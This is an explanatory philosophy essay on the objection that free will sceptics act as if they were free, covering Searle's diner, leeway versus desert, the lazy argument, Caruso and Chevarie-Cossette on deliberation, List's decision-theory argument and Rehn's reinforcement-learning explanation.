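# The objection that everyone acts as if they had free will, and the proposal to pretend that we do

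## What does the objection say, and to whom?

Free will sceptics hold that people lack the power to choose freely, though philosophers disagree about what that power involves. A common objection is that sceptics refute themselves daily, because they choose, plan, praise and blame like everyone else, and so act as if they were free whatever they profess. Some sceptics agree that they act this way, but answer that a person can believe there is no free will and still act as if there were (the "practical pretence"). Their critics reply that choosing to act this way uses the freedom the sceptic denies.

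The American philosopher John Searle illustrates the objection with a diner ordering a meal. In *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will* (Searle 2007), a waiter asks the diner what he would like from the menu. The diner cannot reply that he is a determinist and will just wait and see what happens, because he can make sense of his own remark only if he assumes that he is making it freely, and declining to choose is also a choice. In an earlier version, from Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001), the diner proposes to wait and see what his beliefs and desires will cause. This version shows the oddity better, because he is treating his own order as something to forecast.

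The case contains two claims. The first, that the diner cannot avoid deciding, seems hard to dispute, because even if he sits in silence he has decided to stay silent for now. The second, that in deciding he must take himself to be free, needs an argument. The usual one relies on the openness principle, the claim that to deliberate between options one must presume that each is really available. Searle thinks that if determinism is true, people have acted under a false presupposition every time they have raised their arms, drunk beer, got married or picked chocolate over vanilla. He does not think this shows that determinism is false.

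### What the diner might be denying

"Free" has at least two meanings in this debate, and the objection depends on which one is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of what makes a choice "up to" somebody: she could have chosen otherwise, or she is the source of the choice. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, warns that people who do not say which they mean can end up in a merely verbal dispute.

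Leeway is the real ability to act differently than one does, in exactly the same circumstances. Suppose the diner ordered the fish. He had leeway if he could have ordered the lasagne instead, with his hunger, the prices, his memory of last week's lasagne and everything else up to that moment unchanged.

The other meaning is the control that would make a person deserve praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) takes its account of desert from Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic. In his "basic" sense, a wrongdoer deserves blame just because she did the thing and understood that it was wrong, not because blaming her would do some good. One way to isolate the idea is to imagine an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter or reform anyone. If it would still be right to treat some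 people worse than others for what they did, they deserve it in the basic sense. Most restaurant orders don't raise this question, but one would if the diner took the last portion of fish knowing that his friend had come for it. We could then ask whether he deserves the friend's resentment, apart from any good it might do him.

A philosopher can care about one of these and not much about the other. Pereboom, in a passage that Timpe quotes, holds that what matters most in explaining moral responsibility is how the agent actually produces the action and whether she is its causal source in the right way, not whether she had alternatives.

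Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. In a review of Searle's *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Alfred Mele defines it more strictly, as the thesis that a complete statement of the laws of nature and a complete description of the universe at any one time logically entail a complete description of the universe at any other time. That description would include the diner's order.

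Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true. The Stoic Chrysippus held this view in the third century BC. He thought an action is up to you when it comes about through you, by your own choice among the options as you see them, and not because something outside compels you. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Sceptics hold that people lack free will, whether or not determinism is true.

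Much of the case against compatibilism rests on the Consequence Argument. In Peter van Inwagen's informal version, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists have often answered that "able to do otherwise" means something weaker than van Inwagen supposes. On their reading, a diner could have had the lasagne in the sense that he would have had it if he had chosen it, and that can be true even if determinism is true.

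This answer is too permissive. The encyclopedia's entry on free will describes Luke, an agoraphobic whose condition stops him from even choosing to go outside. It may well be true that Luke would go out if he chose to, but it hardly follows that he is able to. More recent compatibilists treat abilities as dispositions. They argue that a person may keep the ability to decide otherwise while deciding as he does, just as a glass is still fragile while it sits safely on a shelf. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough.

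### Which sceptics it hits

Searle's diner announces that he is a determinist, but a determinist need not be a sceptic about free will. He may be a compatibilist, in which case he can order the soup without inconsistency. Mele points out that Searle defines free will and determinism so that they are incompatible from the start, which obscures this possibility. That is a fair complaint about the book under review, though Searle does argue for the incompatibility in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984). He argues that compatibilists never face the question whether a person could have done otherwise with all other conditions the same, and so they keep only the "verbal shell" of free will.

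A sceptic need not be a determinist either. Hard determinism, the view that nobody has free will because determinism is true, has few defenders today, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics puts universal determinism in doubt. Most current sceptics defend some successor to it. One is hard incompatibilism, which holds that we lack free will whether or not determinism is true. If factors beyond my control determine my choice, I lack the control that desert requires. If nothing determines it, I don't settle which way it goes, and the outcome looks like luck. A sceptic of this sort can give a waiter his order while believing that he deserves no credit for it.

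A critic might say that a free will sceptic who orders in a restaurant has still made a choice. He has, but this is a problem for him only if it conflicts with something he denies. The case directly challenges a sceptic who denies leeway, the ability to do otherwise. Deciding between the fish and the lasagne seems to involve treating both as available, so someone who believes that only one was ever possible needs to explain how he can decide between them. A sceptic who denies only desert, the idea that people deserve praise or blame for what they do, has much less to explain, because ordering lunch doesn't require anyone to deserve anything.

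Searle would not mind this result, because by his own account his objection is about leeway. He calls moral and criminal responsibility "relatively peripheral" to the problem, and says that if people gave up both concepts tomorrow, the conflict between freedom and determinism would be as desperate as before.

The two groups are less distinct than this suggests. A sceptic who rejects desert and also accepts determinism must reject leeway too, at least in the strict sense that holds everything fixed. A sceptic who rejects desert but leaves determinism open can stay neutral about leeway, and then choosing from the menu is no more of a problem for him than for anyone else.

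### Deciding, feeling free, holding responsible

The phrase "acting as if we were free" is also ambiguous. It can mean making decisions, feeling free, or holding people responsible.

Colin McGinn's *Freedom As Determination* describes a second restaurant customer making a decision. John, a fastidious eater, considers every option on the menu. He weighs up which dish will please him most, what each costs, which is healthiest and how he will look eating it, and then he orders. McGinn writes that this would appear to be a paradigm of free decision. Yet everything John does is comparing and picking. The description doesn't mention any belief about what he could have done with the past held fixed, and the sceptic and the critic disagree about whether he must have such a belief.

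Feeling free is a separate matter. Searle traces the conviction of freedom to the experience of acting, of which he thinks deliberation is only a special case. He suggests that people who raise an arm or walk across a room will sense at every point that they could be doing something else. He contrasts this with the experience of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's patients. When Penfield stimulated a patient's motor cortex, the patient's arm moved, but the patient experienced the movement passively, as one hears a sound. In later work Searle says that people experience a "gap" between their reasons and the decision, between the decision and the start of the action, and between starting a long action and carrying it through.

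Some people may not find this gap when they look for it. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, commenting on Gualtiero's *Free Will from Neurobiology?*, calls Searle's account of the experience "suspect". In a case Searle himself describes, a man wakes from hypnosis with an instruction to crawl on the floor. After a while he says he is thinking of investing in floor coverings and gets down to look, and he feels that he is acting freely. Searle thinks such cases are pathological and easy to tell from normal action. He may be right, but they still show that a person can wrongly feel that an action is free.

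Holding people responsible does involve desert. Suppose the food takes an hour because the waiter was chatting in the kitchen, and the diner is angry and thinks the waiter deserves a telling-off. P. F. Strawson called this kind of resentment a reactive attitude, a class that also includes gratitude, guilt and similar responses to a person's good or ill will. A sceptic about desert who resents the waiter has a problem, because his resentment seems to imply that people can deserve blame, which he denies.

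However, complaining is not in itself a problem for the sceptic. The encyclopedia's entry on moral responsibility lists much that sceptics keep. Pereboom would still have people ask a wrongdoer why he did it, demand an apology and press him to reform. These demands protect those he might harm, help to reconcile him with them and improve his character, and none of those purposes requires basic desert. Another sceptic, Bruce Waller, speaks of "take-charge responsibility". A person can take on organising a conference, and value running it, without deserving blame if a snowstorm ruins the event. Sceptics would say the same if the organiser's own laziness ruined it, though most people would disagree. A sceptic's complaint to the manager may therefore look exactly like anyone else's, so it is weak evidence of what he believes about desert.

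An argument about one of these activities does not carry over to the others. People may be able to resent each other less even if they can't stop making decisions. Someone might also make decisions all day without any vivid sense of open alternatives.

### Determinism is not fatalism

People who first hear that everything is determined often ask what the point would be of doing anything. They have run determinism together with fatalism, the thesis that an outcome will come about whatever anyone decides. Determinism does not imply fatalism, and the confusion is old enough to have an ancient name, the "lazy argument" (or "idle argument"). Cicero, in *De Fato*, which he wrote in 44 BC and H. Rackham translated in 1942, reports it roughly like this:

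1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The same reasoning would do away with all action, hence the name. Cicero notes that the argument can even be made without fate, by assuming that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

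Chrysippus answered that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering. He compared the argument to saying that if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. If Laius is fated to have a son, it does not follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Rackham's word for events linked in this way is "condestinate". The mistake is in the first two premises. We cannot infer from the fact that a patient will recover what would have happened if he had not sent for help. Very likely he would have died. Similarly, if the past and the laws of nature fix that the diner will eat the fish, they do so through his ordering it.

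Chrysippus kept some of fatalism. He allowed that some facts are "simple", such as that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. A modern determinist rejects this category, since he thinks Socrates' death, like everything else, depends on what happens beforehand.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, saw a limit to this reply. He thought the lazy argument poor and used a different one. He argued that if everything happens through antecedent causes, then everything happens in a closely woven web, so necessity brings everything about, and so nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, and therefore not everything happens by fate. Pointing out that the doctor's visit is one of the causes doesn't answer this argument, because Carneades never said that effort was useless. His argument is much closer to van Inwagen's than to the lazy one. A determinist who shows that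 his choices make a difference therefore still has to answer whether he could have chosen differently.

Modern sceptics draw the same distinction. Sommers (2005), in *Free Will Skepticism in Action*, pictures fatalism as a map on which many roads all lead to one place. Oedipus is free to take any road, and each ends with his killing his father and marrying his mother. But for the sceptic, character, effort and decisions shape where a person ends up. Sommers denies only that the person is ultimately responsible for having them. So he finds it easy to answer when someone asks why a sceptic would get up in the morning. He has to go to work, he wants to see his baby daughter, and the Red Sox are playing the Yankees.

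In a 1990 Cambridge lecture, reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994), Stephen Hawking said he had noticed that even people who claim that everything is predestined "look before they cross the road". Maybe, he joked, those who don't look don't survive to tell the tale. He described his target as people who also claim that "we can do nothing to change it", which is a fatalist belief, though his remark is often quoted against determinists. Someone who thinks the lorry will hit him or miss him whatever he does has no reason to look, although he might still want to avoid a broken leg if he thinks fate has settled only the date of his death. A determinist has the ordinary reason to look, because he thinks that looking causes people to stop at the kerb and that stopping causes them to live. Hawking's remark about the survivors depends on the same causal connection.

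Hawking's own explanation was that nobody can base their conduct on determinism, because nobody knows what has been determined. A person would have to be very sure that he was destined to hang rather than drown before putting to sea in a small boat in a storm. That is sensible advice, but the lazy argument would fail even if we knew what had been determined. A man who knew that he would hang might live long enough to be hanged partly because he stayed ashore during the storm.

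This makes Searle's diner look like a worse representative of determinism. "Che sarà sarà, I will wait and see" is what a fatalist would say. Determinism gives him no reason to wait, since waiting will probably cause him to miss lunch, and I suspect much of the comedy comes from his overlooking this.

 

Suppose instead that he says he is a determinist, studies the menu for a minute and asks for the fish. Hawking's remark does not apply to him, and he does not need Chrysippus's reply, because he never doubted that his order affects what he eats. Searle's charge still applies to him, namely that he took himself to be free to ask for something else when he asked for the fish.

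## If everyone acts as if they were free, what follows?

A determinist choosing from a menu behaves just like the other customers. Suppose the critics are right that everyone behaves this way, including sceptics about free will. People consider several options, pick one and sometimes wish they had picked another, much as we would expect if they believed they had leeway. Critics have used this to argue that sceptics don't believe what they say, that they contradict themselves, that we may dismiss their view without refuting it, and that free will is probably real. These conclusions rest on different premises, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

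### Do sceptics believe what they say?

1. Anyone who really believed that people never have leeway would not act as if they had it.
2. Sceptics act as if they had it.
3. So sceptics do not really believe that people never have leeway.

The conclusion follows, so a sceptic who grants the observation has to reject the first premise. Gregg Caruso, an American sceptic, offers himself as a counterexample to it. In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (2020), he reports that he chose his clothes one morning by weighing several outfits against the weather, his plans for the day and the people he might see. He believed at the time, and still believes, that causes beyond his control determine his actions, so it must be possible to deliberate while holding that belief.

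Caruso models this on G. E. Moore, who argued in 1939 that there is an external world because he had hands. Caruso says he is more certain of the two facts about his morning than of any philosophical argument against them. A critic can argue in reverse that since nobody can decide rationally while believing in determinism, Caruso didn't do both, and only believes that he believes in determinism. Caruso replies that this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether anyone can do both. He adds that believing that you believe something seems to be enough for believing it.

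The first answer is right, but the second is doubtful. A manager may sincerely say that women are as able as men, yet find some reason to turn down every woman who applies. Most of us would say he is wrong about his own beliefs, because if he believed what he says, he would hire differently. To make the same charge against Caruso, a critic has to say what Caruso would have done differently that morning if he had really been a determinist. Determinism is not fatalism, so a determinist would presumably still have checked the weather and picked a shirt. Caruso did both, so his behaviour is no evidence that he lacks the belief.

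A milder charge is that sceptics believe their view when they are doing philosophy but drop it whenever they have a choice to make. Chevarie-Cossette holds something like this in *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism*. He thinks sceptics can obviously deliberate, and can do so rationally, but perhaps only by silently going back on their doctrine. Even if he is right, this does not make them insincere. They may even still believe the doctrine while they deliberate, just as someone who puts her debts out of her mind on holiday still believes that she owes the money.

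### Can an inconsistent person be right?

1. Sceptics say that nobody has leeway.
2. Whenever they decide something, they take for granted that they have it.
3. These cannot both be true.
4. So scepticism is false.

The second premise relies on the openness principle, which many sceptics reject. Even if it is true, the conclusion does not follow. Sceptics would be wrong about something, but the mistake may lie in what they take for granted when they decide rather than in their philosophy.

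A woman who says there are no ghosts but refuses to go up to the attic at night is also inconsistent, but nobody would cite her behaviour as evidence of ghosts. If it were evidence, then the behaviour of her neighbour, who says he believes in ghosts but sleeps soundly in his attic, would be evidence that there are none.

Chevarie-Cossette thinks that sceptics who deliberate are inconsistent, but he concedes that he has given them no reason to think that anyone is free or responsible. He also allows that a sceptic could call her view true but impossible to hold while she is deciding. Similarly, Bart Streumer defends the theory that all judgements about what is good, or what people ought to do, are false, and he argues that nobody can believe it.

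She could also reply that the inconsistency does little harm. Chevarie-Cossette cites the case of Aron Ralston, who cut off his own hand to escape from under a boulder. If Ralston thought he couldn't do it, there was something irrational about deciding to do it, but he was much better off for having decided.

Inconsistency is more embarrassing for sceptics who give advice. Pereboom and others want people to blame each other less and to change how they punish criminals, so it is fair to ask whether anyone, including the sceptics, could live by the view behind this advice.

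### May we dismiss a view that nobody can live by?

1. If nobody can hold on to a view while doing things that people value and cannot avoid, we may reject it without finding the mistake in the arguments for it.
2. Nobody can hold on to free will scepticism while deliberating.
3. People value deliberation and cannot avoid it.
4. So we may reject free will scepticism without finding the mistake in the arguments for it.

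Chevarie-Cossette defends roughly this argument. He calls the response "dogmatic", though he does not mean this as a criticism. He starts from Moore's argument that I know I have hands, so I know there is an external world, so there must be a mistake somewhere in the arguments of those who doubt it. He then argues in the same way that the Myanmar junta is responsible for atrocities against civilians, so responsibility exists, so there must be a mistake somewhere in the sceptics' arguments. He does not expect either argument to convert a sceptic.

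He also says that we should keep this response for truly far-fetched views, and use it only after showing that the arguments for them can be resisted. A view isn't unlivable just because people lapse from it. If it were, we could dismiss Christianity and anticapitalism in the same way. But a sceptic has to be able to hold her view outside the classroom. This seems a fair standard to apply to Pereboom, who says that people could live by his view.

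Why be dogmatic at all? Chevarie-Cossette thinks that otherwise we risk leading two lives, as Hume did. In practical life we would rely on what we know, and in theoretical life we would refuse to reject anything we could not disprove. Hume describes the experience in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). After reasoning himself into doubting almost everything, he dined, played backgammon and enjoyed himself with his friends. When he thought of going back to his speculations a few hours later, they seemed cold and ridiculous. (Free will was not among his doubts, as he was a compatibilist.)

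However, Hume's evening does not help the dogmatist much. Playing backgammon changed Hume's mood, but it did not reveal a mistake in his reasoning, and he never said that it had. People's psychology determines what they can go on believing over dinner, and there are probably some truths about human beings that they cannot keep in mind while choosing what to eat.

The parallel with Moore is also weaker than it looks. "I have hands" is about as certain as anything can be. "The junta is responsible" sounds nearly as certain, but it can mean two things. One is that the generals ordered the killings, knew what they were doing and ought to be stopped, all of which Pereboom could accept. The other is that they deserve blame in the basic sense, which is all that a sceptic denies. Someone can be sure of the first claim and still doubt the second.

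Moreover, the argument from deliberation is about leeway, while the junta argument is about responsibility. Chevarie-Cossette himself says that doubts about responsibility alone don't stop us from deciding. A child can wonder what to do even if she realises that nobody can hold her responsible for it. So the argument from deliberation lets us dismiss at most the denial of leeway. It doesn't apply to Waller, who thinks that people have free will but are never morally responsible. Chevarie-Cossette seems to see the problem, since he ends by suggesting that sceptics about responsibility should perhaps rely less on claims about free will.

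Even if sceptics who do deny leeway can't apply their view to a choice they are making, they can apply it to other people. A judge who cannot doubt her own leeway while deciding on a sentence can still doubt that the defendant had any when he committed the crime. Treating herself as the exception is awkward, but the doubt may still lead her to give a lighter sentence. Moore's opponent can point to no comparable effect of doubting the external world, and Benjamin Vilhauer has argued that free will scepticism matters in practice in a way that such doubt does not. So I don't think we can dismiss free will scepticism on the same grounds.

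### Does explaining behaviour require free will?

The philosopher Christian List argues that the way we explain human behaviour gives us reason to believe in free will. The practice he has in mind is mainly that of economists and other social scientists, who assume that people choose between options. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues roughly as follows:

1. We can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well.
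2. We can do this only if we understand people as agents who make choices.
3. If we understand them this way, we are assuming that they have free will.
4. If we can explain something only by assuming that a thing exists, we have provisional reason to believe that it does.
5. So we have provisional reason to believe that people have free will.

List defines free will as the combination of acting on goals and beliefs, having alternative possibilities to choose from, and having mental states that cause the resulting actions. Sceptics who deny leeway will object to the alternative possibilities, which he spends most of the paper defending.

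Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, represents a decision as a tree with a branch for each thing the agent could do, and then identifies the rational branch or branches. List points out that this requires distinguishing what is rational from what is possible. If only one branch were ever possible, recommending it would be trivial, and recommending any other would mean telling people to do the impossible.

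List thinks that explaining behaviour raises the same problem. Suppose an economist offers someone different selections of fruit. She takes the apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, and the banana from just a banana and a coconut. If she never has alternatives, List says, we must redescribe the first result roughly as her taking the only fruit she could, the apple, while falsely thinking that all three were possible. This would make the experiment much harder to run, because an economist can see what is on the table but not what she falsely thinks. We might instead count something as an option if someone else in her situation would have taken it. But he argues that we can't tell whether two people are in the same situation until we know that they have the same options.

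A simpler description is that all three fruits are on offer, meaning she would get whichever one she reached for. That can be true even if the past fixes which one she will reach for. The economist can check it by looking at the table. If it is true of both Alice and Bob, they are in the same situation.

This is the weak sense of "could" that failed as an account of ability in the case of Luke, the agoraphobic who would go out if he chose to but cannot choose to. It may still be enough for decision theory. An economist who saw Luke stay at home every day would explain this by a strong preference for staying at home, and would predict his behaviour very well. If the weak sense is enough, we can understand people as making choices without assuming that they have leeway, so the third premise is false when "free will" includes leeway.

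The fourth premise is also open to question. List defends it by comparing free will to gravity and the Higgs boson. Physicists observe neither directly, but believe in both because their best explanations require them. He thinks it is inconsistent to accept that gravity and the Higgs boson are real but treat free will as a useful fiction.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa takes something like the view that List rejects. He calls free will an illusion that is "essential to rational decision making". He knows that he prefers not to jump out of the window, but to choose rationally he has to consider a possible world in which he jumps. List replies that predictable choices can still be free. List doesn't drink alcohol, and anyone who knows him well can predict that he won't order a beer. But he could still order one, even though it would be irrational for him.

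Even so, scientists often rely on assumptions they know to be false. Engineers treat water as a continuous substance when they calculate how it flows through a pipe, although it consists of molecules with gaps between them. A defender of List could reply that we know what water is really like and why the simplification works, and could reasonably ask for a similar explanation of why it works to assume leeway. A sceptic can provide one. If "what she would get if she reached for it" gives the same predictions as "what she could really do", that explains why assuming leeway is useful even if nobody has it.

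### Is this the free will that sceptics deny?

List accepts that the laws of physics may be deterministic, but he thinks people have alternatives anyway, because many different arrangements of particles can underlie the same state of mind. *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description* (Menges, 2021) tests this with the case of Afia, who wants a drink of water. Two different physical states could underlie her desire. Under the laws of physics, one leads to her getting up and the other to her staying where she is. A purely psychological description of Afia leaves both open, so List counts both as possible for her.

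But suppose Afia got up. We can then infer which physical state she was in, and only getting up could follow from that state. Menges concludes that, in one everyday sense, she could not have done otherwise. List might object that Menges is looking for an ability at the level of physics, where nobody should expect to find it. Menges answers that the two sides disagree about whether physical determinism limits what a person can do, so List can't assume that it doesn't. Menges seems right, at least about leeway, since Afia's physical state is one of the circumstances that have to stay the same. A sceptic who denies leeway can therefore accept everything List says about Afia's psychology.

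A sceptic about desert can accept it even more easily. Wright (2022) points out in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* that decision theory models how people pursue their goals and isn't meant to model blame. Its success therefore doesn't show whether anyone has the kind of control that would justify blaming them. List excludes "ultimate freedom", his term for control over everything that shaped one's preferences, from his own definition because he thinks it is unrealistically demanding. But some sceptics say that desert requires this control, and that nobody deserves anything because nobody has it.

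In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) extends the argument to AI systems. On his account, an AI system has free will if we can best explain it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He adds that free will in his sense is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

His argument does count against the claim that nobody ever makes a choice, but most philosophers who call themselves sceptics don't say this.

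### Would determinists behave this way anyway?

We may be able to explain why everyone acts as if they were free without assuming that free will exists or that sceptics are insincere. In *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Erik Rehn suggests that people have to think of themselves as free in order to learn from their choices. His proposal is theoretical, and he reports no experiments of his own. He starts from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to rewards. This method is used to train AI systems and also serves as a model of human learning.

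Rewards and penalties often arrive late, so the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions was responsible. One crude method is to credit whatever it did most recently. Rehn imagines a Wall Street investor who gets to the office, finds that an asset crashed overnight and blames his choice of tie. Another method is to credit every action equally, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did with the moves in each game. That works if the learner can play an enormous number of games, but people often can't risk failing many times. They do better to ask what would have happened if they had acted differently. The investor should ask whether the asset would still have crashed if he had worn another tie.

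To ask this, he has to imagine making a choice he did not make. Rehn thinks this explains why people feel free. If determinism is true, he says, their picture of themselves is flawed, but they cannot learn efficiently without it. Even the most convinced determinists therefore act as if they had free will.

If he is right, people would behave the same way even if nobody had leeway. Sceptics would weigh up their options and regret their mistakes because they have to learn like everyone else. This would also explain why people can't do without the assumption that they have free will, whether or not it is true.

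The weak point is the step from imagining alternatives to believing in leeway. A farmer can ask how the harvest would have turned out if it had rained in June, without supposing that the weather was free to do otherwise. The investor can likewise imagine wearing the other tie without believing that he could have worn it with everything up to that moment unchanged. So Rehn explains well why people think about alternatives, which is a large part of the behaviour that critics point to, but he explains much less well why they would believe in leeway.

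The experiments he cites don't settle this. Jessica Alquist and colleagues (2015) found a link between belief in free will and thinking more about what might have happened. But they were studying the effect of the belief on the thinking, and Rehn needs evidence of the reverse effect.

Later work supports one part of the proposal, Rehn's claim about learning, but it is not evidence about where belief in free will comes from. *Thinking about possibilities*, a research overview, reports that people learn from imagining alternatives to their past choices, and that the lesson can be especially powerful when it comes with regret. One study of children aged four to nine found that even young children felt regret when they were shown that a reward they had missed was better than the one they had got.

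A preprint, *Superstitious conditioning forms the experience of free will under causal determinism*, also traces the belief to learning, but to a different kind. It attributes the experience of free will to "superstitious conditioning", in which a learner connects two events just because they occur close together. Here the two events are the brain activity that prepares a movement and the activity that produces it. Rehn thinks superstition often results from crediting the wrong action, as the investor does with his tie, but he traces the sense of freedom to the more careful learning that would correct the investor's mistake. It is too early to choose between the two proposals, and neither would show that the belief is false, since people who did have leeway would also need to learn from their choices.

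## Does making a decision commit you to believing that your options are open?

Outward behaviour is poor evidence of what people believe about leeway, because a determinist and a libertarian can order the same fish for the same reasons. A more serious objection is that nobody can try to decide between two things unless she thinks she could do either. If so, anyone who denies leeway contradicts herself whenever she makes a decision. She could not avoid the contradiction by giving up blame, because she would still have to make everyday decisions, such as what to have for breakfast.

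### Deciding and predicting

The objection depends on a difference between working out what to do and working out what is true. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, separates three questions people ask about their own future: "Shall I do this or that?", "Should I do it?" and "Will I do it?" Answering the first means making a decision, while answering either of the others means forming a belief, although people often ask what they should do as a way of deciding what to do. For example, a man who knows he follows the critics out of snobbery may predict which film he will see before he has decided to see it.

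Someone who denies that we have leeway can still think about questions of fact. She can wonder whether British seaside towns have a bright future without supposing that things could go either way. Deciding whether to move to one seems different, because it is hard to see how she could weigh moving against staying if she were sure that she couldn't move.

Some philosophers doubt that making a decision differs much from other kinds of inquiry. Aristotle seems to have thought that people who deliberate are looking for the best means to their ends, which is a question of fact, and Karen Nielsen has defended a similar view. If she is right, making decisions should be no harder for a sceptic than any other inquiry. Chevarie-Cossette answers that only available means count. Flying a military jet may be the best way to get from Europe to Australia next week, but a traveller who has no jet and weighs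 it against the scheduled flights is daydreaming. The difficulty therefore remains for a person who denies leeway, because she thinks that all but one of the means on her list are unavailable.

### How the argument developed

Chevarie-Cossette counts Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote about fate around AD 200, among the argument's defenders. The argument's modern history begins with the narrower claim that people cannot deliberate about what they already know they will do. A hiker who knows that she will take the left-hand path, for example, has nothing left to decide. Carl Ginet made this claim in 1962, and Richard Taylor argued for it in 1964.

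Determinists can accept this. They think it is already settled which path the hiker will take, but she usually can't tell which. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, traces part of the argument's appeal to an ambiguity. Saying that the hiker "does not believe it is settled that she will go left" may mean that she has no opinion on whether it is settled, or that she believes it is not settled. Only the second could conflict with determinism, and Ginet's claim supports at most the first.

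Taylor's *Action and Purpose* (1966) went further. A person deciding what to do must regard the choice as up to her, and Taylor took this to mean that she supposes nothing has settled it in advance. Ginet took a similar view the same year. That supposition does conflict with determinism, which holds that something settled her choice long ago.

Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) leaves causes out of it and asks what the person thinks she can do. Caruso quotes the central claim, which is that someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do A, and also that she believes she can do B. She need not have thought about it. Someone who sits down without looking shows in much the same way that she believes there is a chair behind her. The argument is then short:

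1. Anyone who deliberates between two incompatible options believes that each is possible for her.
2. Someone who denies leeway believes that at most one of them is possible for her.
3. So someone who denies leeway and deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

Because everyone deliberates, van Inwagen concludes that rejecting free will condemns a person to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency" (quoted in Kapitan).

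The charge is that sceptics make decisions irrationally. It would be absurd to claim that they cannot make them at all. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, holds that deliberation is rational only if the beliefs that bear on it are consistent. Billy, in his example, knows that he cannot fly to Mars. To decide whether to fly there, Billy would have to think that he could, or at least that he might be able to.

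Pointing out that their decisions turn out well would not help sceptics either. Chevarie-Cossette imagines an eccentric dean who will give you a job if you first deliberate about whether to accept a job that he has not offered you. You would benefit from doing this, but you would still be deliberating about something you knew was not open to you.

### Soldiers, doors and films

Most of the support for the first premise comes from imagined cases. Taylor imagines a soldier who knows that the army enforces its daily orders about carrying arms, and that today's order is already on the noticeboard. The soldier hasn't read it, so he doesn't know whether he will be carrying a weapon. Even so, it seems that he can't deliberate about whether to carry one.

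Van Inwagen imagines a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one door is unlocked and that the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. It seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin, who thinks that determinists can deliberate rationally, agrees, saying that the man can decide which handle to jiggle but not which door to open. Pereboom sees why this should worry sceptics like him. A determinist who accepts that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise believes, whenever she has a decision to make, that only one of her options is open, and she doesn't know which.

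Sceptics reply that making a decision requires only ignorance about what you will do. Before the diner orders, he does not know whether he will have the fish or the lasagne, and nothing he knows rules out either, so he has something to decide. This is roughly what philosophers call epistemic openness. Chevarie-Cossette tests the reply with two examples of trips to the cinema.

On the first trip, he wants to see *The Fabelmans* or *Blade Runner*, and he knows that *Blade Runner* is not showing. He can ask himself which film is better, but he cannot rationally deliberate about which to see. The simple reply explains this well, because he knows something that rules out one of the options.

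On the second trip, he knows that one of the films is not showing but does not know which. Nothing he knows rules out seeing *The Fabelmans* or seeing *Blade Runner*. If not knowing the outcome were enough, he could decide between them, but it seems that he still can't. His belief that one of the two is unavailable stops him, and a person who denies leeway has the same belief about every pair of options she considers.

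Nearly everyone who has written about such cases agrees that the film-goer can't rationally decide, including Nelkin and Pereboom, who both accept that ignorance is not enough. Nielsen is an exception. Readers who side with her may be thinking of a different question, since the film-goer can certainly decide which cinema to try first, or which film he would pick if both were on.

Chevarie-Cossette also explains what would be wrong with deciding to do something without believing that you can. People make decisions, like promises, partly so that they and others can plan. "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot" is useless to a friend, because she can't arrange her afternoon around it. The film-goer's announcement that he will see *Blade Runner* is not much more helpful if, for all he knows, it isn't on.

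Whether you can sensibly choose can depend on how likely it is that an option is closed. If a waiter says that one of the hundred dishes on the menu is off but can't remember which, you can still order. If he says that ninety-nine are off, you can't sensibly choose until he finds out which one is left. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that having two options with one closed is more like the second case. He adds that if he is wrong, perhaps sceptics deliberate irrationally only when they have enough options. But a sceptic believes that all but one of her options are closed, however many there are, so she would become less rational as the menu got longer. This seems implausible of real diners, which is some reason to suspect that the sceptic's belief about her options differs from the film-goer's in a way that matters.

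### What must a person presume?

The openness principle requires a deliberator to presume that each option is available, which is weaker than believing it. For example, James is choosing between two streets on his way to work and has no opinion about whether roadworks have closed either of them. He can reasonably take it for granted that both are open and pick one.

In a later textbook chapter, *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen (2009) argues that deciding whether to do something requires believing that it is possible, which is more than not believing that it is impossible. He imagines that you are wondering whether to leave a room when you hear a click, which may or may not have been someone locking the only door. He finds that he could not go on trying to decide whether to leave, though he could decide whether to get up and try the handle, or whether to leave if the door turned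 out to be unlocked. You don't know what the click was, so you don't believe that leaving is impossible, but you have stopped believing that it is possible.

This case is less convincing than the two doors. Many people would think "I'm off", reach for the handle, and only then discover that the door was locked. If the click does stop someone, it is probably because it gives him a reason for doubt, and James has no such reason.

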